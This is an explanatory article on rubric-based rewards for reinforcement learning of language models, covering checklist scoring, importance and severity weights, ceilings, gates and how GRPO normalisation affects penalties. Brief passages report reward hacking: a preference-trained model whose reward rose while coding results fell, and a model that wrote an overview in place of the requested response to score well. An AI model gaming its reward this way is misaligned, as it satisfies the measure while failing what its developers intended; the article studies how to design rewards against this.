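# Rubric-based rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks: weighting violated requirements by importance and severity

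## How a checklist becomes a training reward

A rubric-based reward is a score for a language model's response, based on a second language model's check of that response against a written list of requirements. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, where a model writes responses to a prompt, receives a score (the reward) for each, and changes so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Because the model learns from these scores, it cannot learn from anything they leave out.

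For some tasks the reward is easy to compute. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it required the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. It checked programs with a compiler and a set of test cases. A letter of complaint or a summary of the research on back pain can't be checked this way. Two good letters may not share a sentence, so there is no reference answer to compare them with, and a script that counts words or looks for keywords will miss most of what makes them good. DeepSeek had already made this distinction in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation. For creative writing, which has no definitive right answer, the company used a model as the grader.

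The traditional grader is a reward model, which developers train to score responses by having it predict which of two responses people preferred. DeepSeek used one for the helpfulness part of R1's training, and the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, got worse. This familiar problem is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but what the developers wanted it to measure doesn't improve or gets worse. DeepSeek found that longer training on the preference reward could cause reward hacking, and used that reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

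A capable general-purpose model can also grade responses by giving each one an overall mark, but nobody can tell what that mark is based on. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, give an example in which the prompt asked for a Spanish translation of a one-line greeting. One response was correct, and the other started in Spanish but collapsed into fragments of several languages. Their judge gave both 100 out of 100. When the same judge was given a checklist asking whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct response 95.2 and the other 0. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call the single mark holistic and place the atomic rubric at the other end of the scale. With an atomic rubric, the judge decides whether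 the response meets each small requirement, not how well it does so, and a person can at least find the mistake if the judge gets one wrong.

### One training step

In an invented example, a building manager asks for a short notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. The rubric has four requirements, with weights that add up to ten. The model in training writes a group of four responses. The judge decides whether each response meets each requirement, which gives sixteen verdicts. For each response, a formula then adds up the weights of the requirements it meets and divides the sum by ten.

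| Requirement | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct date and hours | 4 | met | met | violated | violated |
| Names the affected floors | 3 | met | violated | met | violated |
| Advises tenants to store water | 2 | met | met | met | met |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | met | met | met | met |
| **Reward** | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

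The bottom row comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that most rubric-based training in this literature uses and that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO ignores how high a reward is in absolute terms and asks how it compares with the other rewards in the group. For response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

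where $r_i$ is the response's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. The four notices have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so A's advantage is (1.0 − 0.65) / 0.25 = 1.4.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response then gets that response's advantage. The update makes the tokens of A more likely and those of D less likely, in proportion to each response's advantage. To keep the model from changing too much, GRPO limits how much credit a single update can get for shifting a token's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The older algorithm, PPO, needed a second trained model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate a response's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement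 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when the responses to a prompt score nearly alike, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small differences between them into large advantages.

For the first version of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every training step, for a total of 512 responses. Checking those responses against a rubric of ten requirements, one requirement at a time, would take 5,120 verdicts before each update to the model.

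B never tells the tenants which floors will lose water, but it still gets a positive advantage because it scored above its group's average. C gives the wrong hours, which arguably makes it worse than no notice, yet the update only slightly discourages it. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection, that adding up points can give quite different patterns of verdicts the same reward. A notice with the right hours that left out the floors and ran to 200 words would also score 0.6. In the same group as C, it would get the same advantage, because the update uses only the reward.

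### Requirements, judge and formula

C's score of 0.6 depends on three decisions, each of which a developer can change separately: what the requirements say, who judges the answer, and how the verdicts combine. If the first requirement had asked only for "a date and a time", C would have met it. A weak model acting as judge might not have noticed that the hours are wrong. A different formula could have given C a zero with the same rubric and sixteen verdicts. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, formally divide the system into the same three parts: a rubric generator, a criterion evaluator and an aggregation step. If developers change the rubric, judge and formula together and the model improves, the improvement is poor evidence for any one of the changes.

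For the combining step there are two broad approaches, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, supply the usual names. In explicit aggregation the judge gives a separate verdict on each requirement and a fixed formula does the rest, most often the weighted average from the table:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of requirement $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. An automatic mathematics checker is the special case with a single requirement of weight one.

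In implicit aggregation, the judge gets the whole list at once, with labels such as "essential" or "optional" instead of numerical weights, and returns one score for the response. Nobody has to choose weights, and the judge can in principle account for how the failures interact. But the scoring is again partly opaque, because the list doesn't show how much each requirement counted toward the score.

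An explicit formula can also combine the rubric score with other scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models to write research reports, has a judge score each requirement from 0 to 4 and averages the scores, weighted by importance. This average makes up half of the final reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of the search tool. A requirement with a fifth of the rubric's weight therefore accounts for only a tenth of the final reward.

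A developer could give a reward of 1 to a response that meets every requirement and 0 to any other, but on hard prompts this leaves very little to learn from. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tested frontier models on 75 prompts with rubrics written by human experts. The best model met every requirement on only 40.4% of the prompts, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. GRPO compares the rewards within a group of responses, so when every response scores 0, there are no differences to learn from. Partial credit separates responses that nearly succeed from those that fail badly, but it also lets a response earn points while failing an important requirement.

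### Where the idea came from

Rubrics come from schools, where they make grading less dependent on who grades. In AI, both surveys trace the approach back to Constitutional AI (2022), which used written principles to guide a model's feedback on responses. Those principles were the same for every prompt, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues wrote a separate checklist for each instruction. They believed they were the first to bring such checklists from evaluation into reinforcement learning.

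The checklists were built from 130,000 instructions in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Asking a model to turn each instruction directly into a checklist tended to produce restatements of the instruction, so four small models of very different ability first wrote responses. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used these attempts to list the ways a response could fail, phrasing each as a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. Before this training, the model being trained averaged 77.3 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Training on the directly written checklists lowered its average to 76.9, while training on the checklists built from failures raised it to 78.6.

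In the first experiments, the model sometimes hacked the reward by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The fix was to add the same requirement for every prompt, with the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a fitting tone.

The 72-billion-parameter model rated each response on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the average became the response's score for that requirement. If code could check a requirement exactly, such as whether the text contains three commas, a small program also returned 0 or 100, and the score was the mean of the program's result and the model's average rating. The response's total score was a weighted average of its scores on all requirements.

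Viswanathan and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to a prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one requirement. For those pairs, DPO used only which response had the higher total score, so it treated a one-point lead the same as a sixty-point lead. GRPO also uses the size of the gap, so the exact size of a weight or penalty has more influence there than it had in this experiment. They left training with algorithms of that type for future work.

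The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they trained, next to two of the alternatives they tried. Skywork is a leading reward model.

| | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
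| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The second and last rows used the same judge model with nearly identical prompts, but the second row had no checklist, and its student got worse on all five tests. This is fairly strong evidence that breaking the judgment into requirements helps in itself. The comparison gives little evidence about the weights, since no row uses the checklist without them. The gains are also uneven. The checklist model only went from 72.5 to 72.6 on the strictest IFEval measure, and training with the reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. When the student started as a base model with no instruction training, the checklist method did not beat ordinary fine-tuning on FollowBench.

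Judging all 130,000 instructions took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, roughly thirty times as long as the training, which took about three hours on the same kind of machine. Using five ratings per requirement instead of 25 cut the judging to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were similar, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### How common rubric rewards are now

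DeepSeek used a reward model for R1's helpfulness but dropped such models altogether for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to verify, it now uses rubrics. The model being trained acts as its own judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though they warn that companies often document these practices only in part.

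Academic work has spread to longer and messier tasks. *Agent-R²* (2026) uses GRPO with rubric scores to train a 4-billion-parameter model to produce office documents, and its judge looks at images of the finished pages and at the formulas inside the spreadsheets. On a smaller scale, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model of the same size on about 320 prompts, each with roughly seven yes/no requirements. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of responses with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30. This result is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen using those same 81 prompts. The average training score peaked in the third pass through the data and fell in the fourth and fifth.

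## The arithmetic of counting, weighting and capping violations

The notice that gave tenants the wrong hours still scored 0.6 because, in a weighted average, a response can make up for any failure by doing well on other requirements. Decision theorists call this compensation. Calculating how much compensation a formula allows does not require training a model.

Suppose the parent of an eight-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C asks a chatbot what to do. At that age a fever can be the only sign of a serious infection, so the answer has to tell the parent to take the baby to a doctor. A hypothetical rubric for this prompt has eight requirements whose weights add up to 16.

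| Requirement | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby at once | essential | 5 |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | important | 3 |
| Warns against giving fever medicine without medical advice | important | 3 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | minor | 1 |
| Advises the parent to keep offering feeds | minor | 1 |
| Advises against wrapping the baby up warmly | minor | 1 |
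| Explains any medical terms | minor | 1 |
| Acknowledges that the parent is worried | minor | 1 |

An essential requirement is one whose failure makes a response unacceptable, however good the rest is. Response A is a kind, well-organized guide to caring for a feverish baby that meets every requirement except the essential one, which is to send the parent to a doctor at once. Response B meets the essential requirement and covers everything else, but it half-violates three minor requirements: it is vague about the thermometer, mentions feeding only in passing and partly explains a medical term.

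### Counting

The simplest score is the share of requirements that a response meets. If it violates $k$ of $n$ requirements, it gets

$$S_{\text{count}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

A violates one of the eight requirements and scores 0.875. B violates three and scores 0.625, because a plain count treats a partial violation as a full one. Training on this score would push the model towards A, the dangerous response. Not mentioning the doctor lowers the score by 0.125, the same as leaving out a kind word for the parent.

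A count also depends on how the designer divides the list. If the designer splits the temperature requirement into two, one about which thermometer to use and the other about where to place it, a response that skips the subject has two violations instead of one. It loses 2/9 of the score (0.22) rather than 1/8 (0.125), though the advice is no more important than before. Atomic rubrics encourage this kind of splitting, so skipping a topic that divides easily into parts lowers the score more than skipping one that doesn't.

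Overlapping requirements cause a similar problem. If a rubric asks for plain language and for an explanation of any medical terms, one unexplained word can violate both, so the response is penalized twice for one fault. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list redundancy as one of nine ways a rubric can fail. They compared requirements in pairs and measured how alike the near-duplicates were. This measure responded when they planted duplicates in 60 rubrics, but not to any of the seven other kinds of damage they tested in the same way.

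Similarity won't catch every overlap. "Sends the parent to a doctor at once" and "does not suggest waiting until morning" are worded differently, but the same bad advice violates both. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) criticizes flat sums for treating a rubric as an unordered checklist. Its method draws a graph of which requirements depend on which, then adjusts each requirement's score based on the others before adding the scores.

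The last problem with counting is that each failure lowers the score less on a longer list, an effect usually called dilution. If the fever rubric had ten more minor requirements, all of which A meets, A's score would rise from 0.875 to 17/18, or 0.94, even though A still lacks the advice to take the baby to a doctor.

### Weighting by importance and severity

The obvious repair is to charge more for worse violations. Importance is how much a requirement matters to the task, and the designer fixes it before seeing any response. Severity is how badly a particular response violates the requirement, here from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The penalty for a violation is the two multiplied together, and the score is what remains after subtracting all penalties:

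$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the importance of requirement $j$ and $v_j$ is the severity of its violation. A has one penalty of 5 × 1 = 5 and scores 1 − 5/16 = 0.69. B has three penalties of 1 × 0.5, which makes 1.5 in total, and scores 0.91.

Importance weights account for most of B's lead over A. With weights but only yes/no verdicts, B would lose three full points and score 0.81, which is 0.125 more than A. Adding severity widens the lead to 0.22.

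A score of 0.69 is still too high for an answer that could lead to the baby's death. A response that sends the parent to a doctor and meets both important requirements, but misses all five minor ones, gets the same 11/16 as A. They tie because an essential requirement, with a weight of 5, counts as much as five minor ones, however many other requirements a response meets.

Weighting does not prevent dilution either. The ten extra minor requirements bring the total weight to 26 and raise A's score to 1 − 5/26 = 0.81. To keep A at 0.69, the designer would have to raise the essential weight from 5 to about 9.5, and raise it again whenever someone added more requirements.

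Real rubrics can be much longer than this. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, has 129 requirements at four levels of importance. When all of them apply, the heaviest is the accuracy of the final calculation, with 10.36% of the total weight, and the lightest is the file extension, with 0.08%. The designers clearly did try to weight by importance, since an equal share would be under 0.8%. A spreadsheet whose only fault was a wrong final calculation would nevertheless score almost 0.90. (In practice, a mistake like that would probably violate other requirements as well.)

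The same benchmark counters dilution by giving each category of requirements a fixed share of the total weight, so that a new requirement takes weight only from others in its category. If the fever rubric reserved 5/16 of the weight for the essential requirement, the ten additions would divide the minor requirements' 5/16 into smaller pieces and A would stay at 0.69. Another option is to deduct a fixed amount for each point of violated weight, say 1/16, without dividing by the total. A again stays at 0.69, but on the longer list a response that violates everything scores 1 − 26/16, which is below zero. Both remedies keep the deduction for violating the essential requirement constant as the list grows, but neither prevents compensation.

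A requirement's effective weight may also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly tell met requirements from violated ones and still leave a larger gap between their scores on some requirements than on others. If the judge gave a violated essential requirement 0.5 instead of 0, A would lose 2.5 points instead of 5 and score 0.84. Replacing the verdicts with the judge's probabilities, another common method, doesn't necessarily help, because confident judgments have probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes the result much like a yes/no score.

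### Points for success or penalties for failure

A designer can award points for requirements met or subtract points for requirements violated, and it is tempting to think that penalties are stricter. With yes/no verdicts they aren't. Let $c_j$ again be 1 for a met requirement and 0 for a violated one, and let $W$ be the total weight. Then

$$-\frac{\sum_j w_j (1 - c_j)}{W} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{W} - 1$$

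For every response, the penalty score on the left is the reward score minus one, so both scores put responses in the same order with the same gaps between them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which cancels the constant and makes the advantages identical.

The two scores are no longer equivalent if only one of them uses severity. Under a yes/no reward, B's vague thermometer advice counts as either meeting the requirement or violating it, while a graded penalty can deduct half a point. If the reward also gives half credit, the two scores are equivalent again.

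Clipping breaks it in a less obvious way. The usual formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives it, allows negative weights for behavior the response should avoid, divides by the positive weights only, and then cuts off the result at 0 and 1:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the description in item $j$ fits the response and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose we add the item "recommends an adult dose of a painkiller" to the fever rubric, with a weight of −8. A response that does this and earns 5 points elsewhere gets (5 − 8)/16, which is negative, so its reward is 0. A response that does it and earns only 1 point elsewhere also gets 0, as does a useless response that earns nothing and recommends nothing. Because all three rewards are equal, training doesn't favor the useless response over the dangerous ones.

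The item can also be written as a positive requirement, "does not recommend an adult dose of a painkiller", with a weight of 8. The total weight then becomes 24, and the three responses score 0.21, 0.04 and 0.33. Without clipping, the two wordings would rank all responses in the same order. With clipping, the three responses tie under the negative wording, while the useless but harmless response ranks first under the positive wording.

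### Ceilings and their alternatives

A ceiling limits compensation directly by capping the score of any response that violates an essential requirement. With a ceiling of 0.40, A's score drops from 0.69 to 0.40, while B keeps its 0.91. Adding minor requirements can no longer raise A's score, even if A meets them all.

The closest match to this rule in the literature comes from a different field. Bottarelli, Epiphaniou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems*, propose a way to score systems that verify people's identities, with over 400 measures in six areas. They noticed that even with weights, a system could get a medium-high score after failing something critical. Their formula for the final score is

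$$S_{\text{capped}} = \min\left(S,\ \min_j \text{cap}_j\right)$$

where $\text{cap}_j$ is the ceiling attached to measure $j$ if the system fails it, and 100% if it doesn't. Each measure has two ceilings, one for the component it belongs to and one for the whole area. A system without automated password recovery, for instance, can get at most 40% for that component and 80% for resilience overall. A ceiling of 100% means that the measure isn't mandatory.

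They also had to let assessors leave out components that a system will never have, because a mandatory measure that doesn't apply would otherwise cap the score. Rubrics can fail in the same way. If a rubric written for newborns were applied to a question about a ten-year-old, the cap could limit every response to a maximum of 0.40.

A designer can also heavily penalize an essential failure in several other ways. A gate caps the score at zero. A multiplier reduces the score by a factor, such as 0.4, when the response violates an essential requirement. The designer can also put several requirements into one group that earns its weight only if the response meets all of them, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls conjunctive grouping.

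Two more responses help to tell these rules apart. Response C has A's fault and also leaves out the danger signs. Response D is a single sentence: "Take her to the emergency department now." It meets the essential requirement, and it meets one minor requirement because it uses no medical terms. It completely violates the other six.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
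| Importance × severity | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| The same, with a ceiling of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| The same, with a gate | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.375 |
| The same, multiplied by 0.4 | 0.275 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Essential and important requirements in one group | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The third row shows the ceiling's flaw. C is worse than A, but both score 0.40, so the model gets no credit for listing the danger signs. After missing the essential requirement, a response can lose another 4.6 points before its score drops. With the ten extra minor requirements, this margin grows to 10.6 points. Dilution no longer raises A's score, but it makes ties more common. A gate creates even more ties, because every response that fails the essential requirement scores zero.

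Multiplying by 0.4 still separates A and C, which score 0.275 and 0.20, but it shrinks the difference between them from 0.19 to 0.075. It also allows a little dilution again, since A would score 0.32 on the longer list. However, a response that fails the essential requirement always scores below 0.4, and it still gains from every other requirement it meets. On the arithmetic alone, this seems to me the best of the simple rules.

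The ceiling of 0.40 is too high to rank Response D correctly. D's one blunt sentence gets the baby to a doctor, so it is a better answer than A's long guide, but D scores 0.375 and A scores 0.40. A response that met only the essential requirement would score 5/16, or 0.31, so the ceiling has to be below 0.31 to guarantee that any response meeting that requirement outscores any that doesn't. Weights alone could guarantee this only if the essential requirement weighed more than all the others combined, which here means more than 11, and the important requirements would then hardly count.

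Grouping penalizes D the most. D leaves out the two important requirements, so it loses all 11 of the group's points and falls far below A. Grouping is suitable only for requirements that are worthless without one another, such as the name of a medicine and its dose.

When several ceilings apply to a response, Bottarelli and colleagues use the lowest, so the order of the checks doesn't matter. But a second essential failure often doesn't lower the score further. For example, if two essential requirements each have a ceiling of 0.40, a response that violates both can score the same as a response that violates one. If each failure instead multiplies the score by 0.4, two failures leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the score and five leave about 0.01, which is practically a gate.

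Ceilings also create a jump in the reward. With graded severities, the designer has to decide how severe a violation must be before the ceiling applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a response tells the parent to see a doctor but is unclear about the urgency. If the judge finds no other fault, the response scores 0.85 when the severity is rated 0.49 and 0.40 when it is rated 0.50. This 0.01 difference in the rating changes the reward more than violating both important requirements would.

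The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has an even larger jump. It sets the reward to zero if any essential requirement scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. Under this gate, a response to the fever rubric that met everything else would get 0.84 if it scored 0.50 on the essential requirement, but 0 if it scored 0.49. A designer can remove the jump by lowering the ceiling gradually as severity rises, for example from 1 for no violation to 0.70 for a half violation and 0.40 for a complete one.

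### Compensation in decision theory

People who rank countries, building sites or investments have argued for decades about compensation, which means letting a high value on one measure offset a low value on another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available rules by how they allow this. In a fully compensatory rule, such as the weighted average, the gain needed to offset a given loss is constant. In a partially compensatory rule, the gain needed grows as the low value falls. In a non-compensatory rule, the weakest measure limits the score however high the others are. The paper also cites Peter Fishburn's stricter 1976 definition of a non-compensatory rule, which takes into account which option is better on each measure but not by how much.

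Their review is blunt about weights: changing them changes who decides what matters, but not the degree of compensation. What does change it is the formula, and the standard family of alternatives is the generalized mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{\sum_j w_j x_j^p}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $x_j$ is the score on measure $j$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls towards 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which the United Nations uses in its Human Development Index, and as $p$ falls without limit it becomes the minimum.

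This family is of little use for yes/no rubrics. When every $x_j$ is 0 or 1, raising it to a positive power changes nothing, so for $p > 0$, $M_p$ is the weighted average raised to the power $1/p$ and ranks responses in the same order as the average. At $p = 0$ and below, violating any requirement makes the score zero, even if the only violation is failing to acknowledge the parent's worry. To treat one requirement as essential and the others as negotiable, a designer has to single it out explicitly, for example with a ceiling or a gate.

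The review also tried 17 methods on ten invented countries. Most rankings were similar. Switching from the average to the minimum moved no country by more than two places, and the methods disagreed mainly about countries with very uneven results. The choice of formula may matter more in training, because a model changes in response to its scores and the invented countries could not. If lopsided responses like A get high rewards, the model will probably write more of them.

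*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2005) traces a different approach to 1965, when engineers at the consultancy SEMA ran into serious drawbacks using a weighted sum to help firms choose new activities. They turned to Bernard Roy, who devised a method called ELECTRE. It compares options in pairs. One option counts as at least as good as another if criteria with enough of the total weight support the claim and no criterion opposes it too strongly. The weights measure how much each criterion's support counts, rather than how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. A later version added a veto threshold. An option that is worse than its rival by more than this amount on any single criterion cannot count as at least as good, however much weight supports it.

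*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four equally weighted criteria. One option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the other scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher weighted average, 8.125 to 8.100. But with a veto threshold of 3, it cannot be judged at least as good as the second, because it scores 3.1 lower on the last criterion.

A veto of this kind would stop A from ranking level with B, as a ceiling does, but it would still let A rank above C. A and C both fail the essential requirement completely, so neither is worse on it, and A ranks higher because it does better on the danger signs. A ceiling ties A with C because it is applied to each response separately, without comparing them.

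A version of ELECTRE called ELECTRE III also avoids the jump, using the same idea as the gradually falling ceiling. A criterion's opposition grows steadily from zero to a full veto as the deficit increases, and strong opposition reduces the credibility of the claim before the veto is complete.

ELECTRE is hard to use for training because it produces comparisons, while GRPO needs a number for each response. The 2010 survey acknowledges that the methods aren't suitable when every option must have a score. Two options can also be incomparable, and preferences can be circular. *ELECTRE-Score* (Figueira, Greco and Roy, 2019) later derived scores, but it gives each option a range. In its example of five possible sites for a hotel, one site's score lies somewhere between 33 and 83 out of 100. Ceilings, gates and factors get some of the effect of a veto into a single number, but they also produce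 ties and jumps.

### Checking what survives a core failure

Designers can test a rubric for compensation before they train anything. Aich and colleagues ask what fraction of the score a response would keep if it failed one core requirement and met all the others. They take the worst case, which is the core requirement with the smallest weight:

$$\text{retention} = \max_{i \in \text{core}} \left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

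The answer is 0.69 for the fever rubric, which has one essential requirement, and 0.81 for the longer version. The average was 0.95 across 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and command-line tasks.

That figure depends heavily on which requirements count as core. A language model playing five expert personas decided this by majority vote. It applied the label generously, and core requirements held 83.5% of the weight on average. A rubric with twenty equally weighted core requirements would have a retention of 0.95 by construction, and there may be nothing wrong with it. A response that failed every core requirement would keep only about 0.165 of the score on average, assuming no negative weights.

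Their comparison of the weights with the panel's votes is harder to dismiss. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the two, the weights tended to put more of the score on requirements that fewer panelists thought essential. The panelists were simulated, so they could be wrong in some of these cases, but a designer who finds this pattern should at least recheck the weights.

The retention formula uses only the weights, and Aich and colleagues didn't measure gates or other non-additive rules. A designer can easily extend the check to these rules without a judge or a model. The designer makes up verdicts for a response that completely violates one essential requirement and meets everything else, then runs them through the whole scoring formula, including any ceilings. For the fever rubric, this response scores 0.69 with weights alone, 0.40 with the ceiling, 0.275 with the factor and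 0 with the gate. The designer should then score a response that meets only the essential requirement, which gets 0.31 under all four rules. A rule passes if it gives this second response the higher score, so the factor and the gate pass, while the weights alone and the ceiling of 0.40 fail.

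## What group-based training does to weights and penalties

A scoring rule can rank a dangerous answer below a safe one and still have little effect on the model, because GRPO doesn't use scores directly. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the size of a penalty, which is often what the designer was trying to set.

### One penalized response in a group of eight

Suppose eight responses to a prompt would all score $s$, but one fails an essential requirement and loses a penalty $d$. The mean falls to $s - d/8$. Seven responses now lie $d/8$ above it and the penalized one lies $7d/8$ below it, so the standard deviation is

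$$\text{std} = \sqrt{\frac{7\,(d/8)^2 + (7d/8)^2}{8}} = \frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,d$$

and the penalized response's advantage is

$$A = \frac{-7d/8}{\sqrt{7}\,d/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

The $d$ has dropped out. A penalty of 0.01 and a penalty of 1,000 both give −2.65, and the other seven responses get +0.38 either way. In a group of $G$ responses the figure is $-\sqrt{G-1}$. If $k$ responses share the same penalty, each gets $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which is only −1 when half the group fails. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$. That turns −2.65 into −2.47, but $d$ still cancels.)

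Very small penalties therefore act like large ones. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows this in a simple navigation task where an agent loses reward for stepping in lava. When the penalty was added to the other rewards before normalization, a weight of 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum. Visits fell gradually as the weight rose when each reward was normalized before weighting.

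### When the size matters

The other seven responses rarely tie. When their scores differ, the size of the penalty changes the relative spacing of scores within the group, and therefore the advantages. In the next table, four responses score 0.9, three score 0.8, and the eighth, which fails an essential requirement, has a different score in each row.

| Score of the failing response | Its advantage | Advantage at 0.8 | Advantage at 0.9 |
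|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| 0.4 | −2.53 | 0 | +0.63 |
| 0 | −2.61 | +0.17 | +0.52 |
| −10 | −2.65 | +0.36 | +0.39 |

Lowering the failing response from 0.7 to a ceiling of 0.4 strengthens the push against it by more than a quarter. Replacing the ceiling with a gate adds only 3%. Meanwhile, the gap between the good and middling responses shrinks from 1.44 to 0.35, and with a score of −10 it almost disappears. A huge penalty adds very little deterrence, and the model learns almost nothing from that group about the other requirements.

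A penalty has a much larger effect if it changes the order of the scores. In a group of two, the higher score always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1. If the long fever guide that never mentions a doctor (0.69) is grouped with the blunt sentence that does (0.375), the guide gets +1. Capping the guide's score at 0.40 doesn't change this, because 0.40 is still the higher score. Multiplying the original score by 0.4 instead lowers it to 0.275, so the guide gets −1 and the blunt sentence gets +1.

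Some variants of GRPO skip the division. Dr. GRPO, for example, only subtracts the mean, so the penalized response in the group of eight gets $-7d/8$, and doubling the penalty doubles its effect. But skipping the division can hurt training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO reached the correct format 76% of the time on average. Without the division, the average was 0%, and accuracy was also slightly lower.

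### When every response fails

If all eight responses fail the essential requirement and score at the 0.40 ceiling, the training software sets every advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, just as it would under a gate.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the group-based update exactly for pass/fail rewards. When $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the update equals the average direction that separates passes from failures, multiplied by the standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This multiplier is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning all responses pass or all fail. If the model passes with probability $p$, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. The paper applies this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and finds that 44% of groups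 of eight would be unanimous.

The figure is worse when success is rare. If a model sends the parent to a doctor in 5% of its responses, 66% of groups of eight will contain no such response. Groups of 32 would reduce that to 19% but require four times as many responses and verdicts.

When every response fails the essential requirement, the 0.4 multiplier shrinks all the scores, their mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are the same as with no multiplier. The model keeps learning to list danger signs and explain thermometers even though it never mentions a doctor. A ceiling stops that learning, at least for responses that score high enough to reach it. Neither rule can teach the model to meet the essential requirement until some response does better on it than another.

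Finer scores can make identical rewards within a group less common. *ARBOR* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching, and adds rubric scores for how they searched. Among groups in which every attempt gave a wrong answer, the share with identical rewards fell by 54–61%. Graded severity could also separate responses to the fever prompt. A response that vaguely suggests a doctor would score higher than one that never does, provided the ceiling doesn't lower both scores to 0.40.

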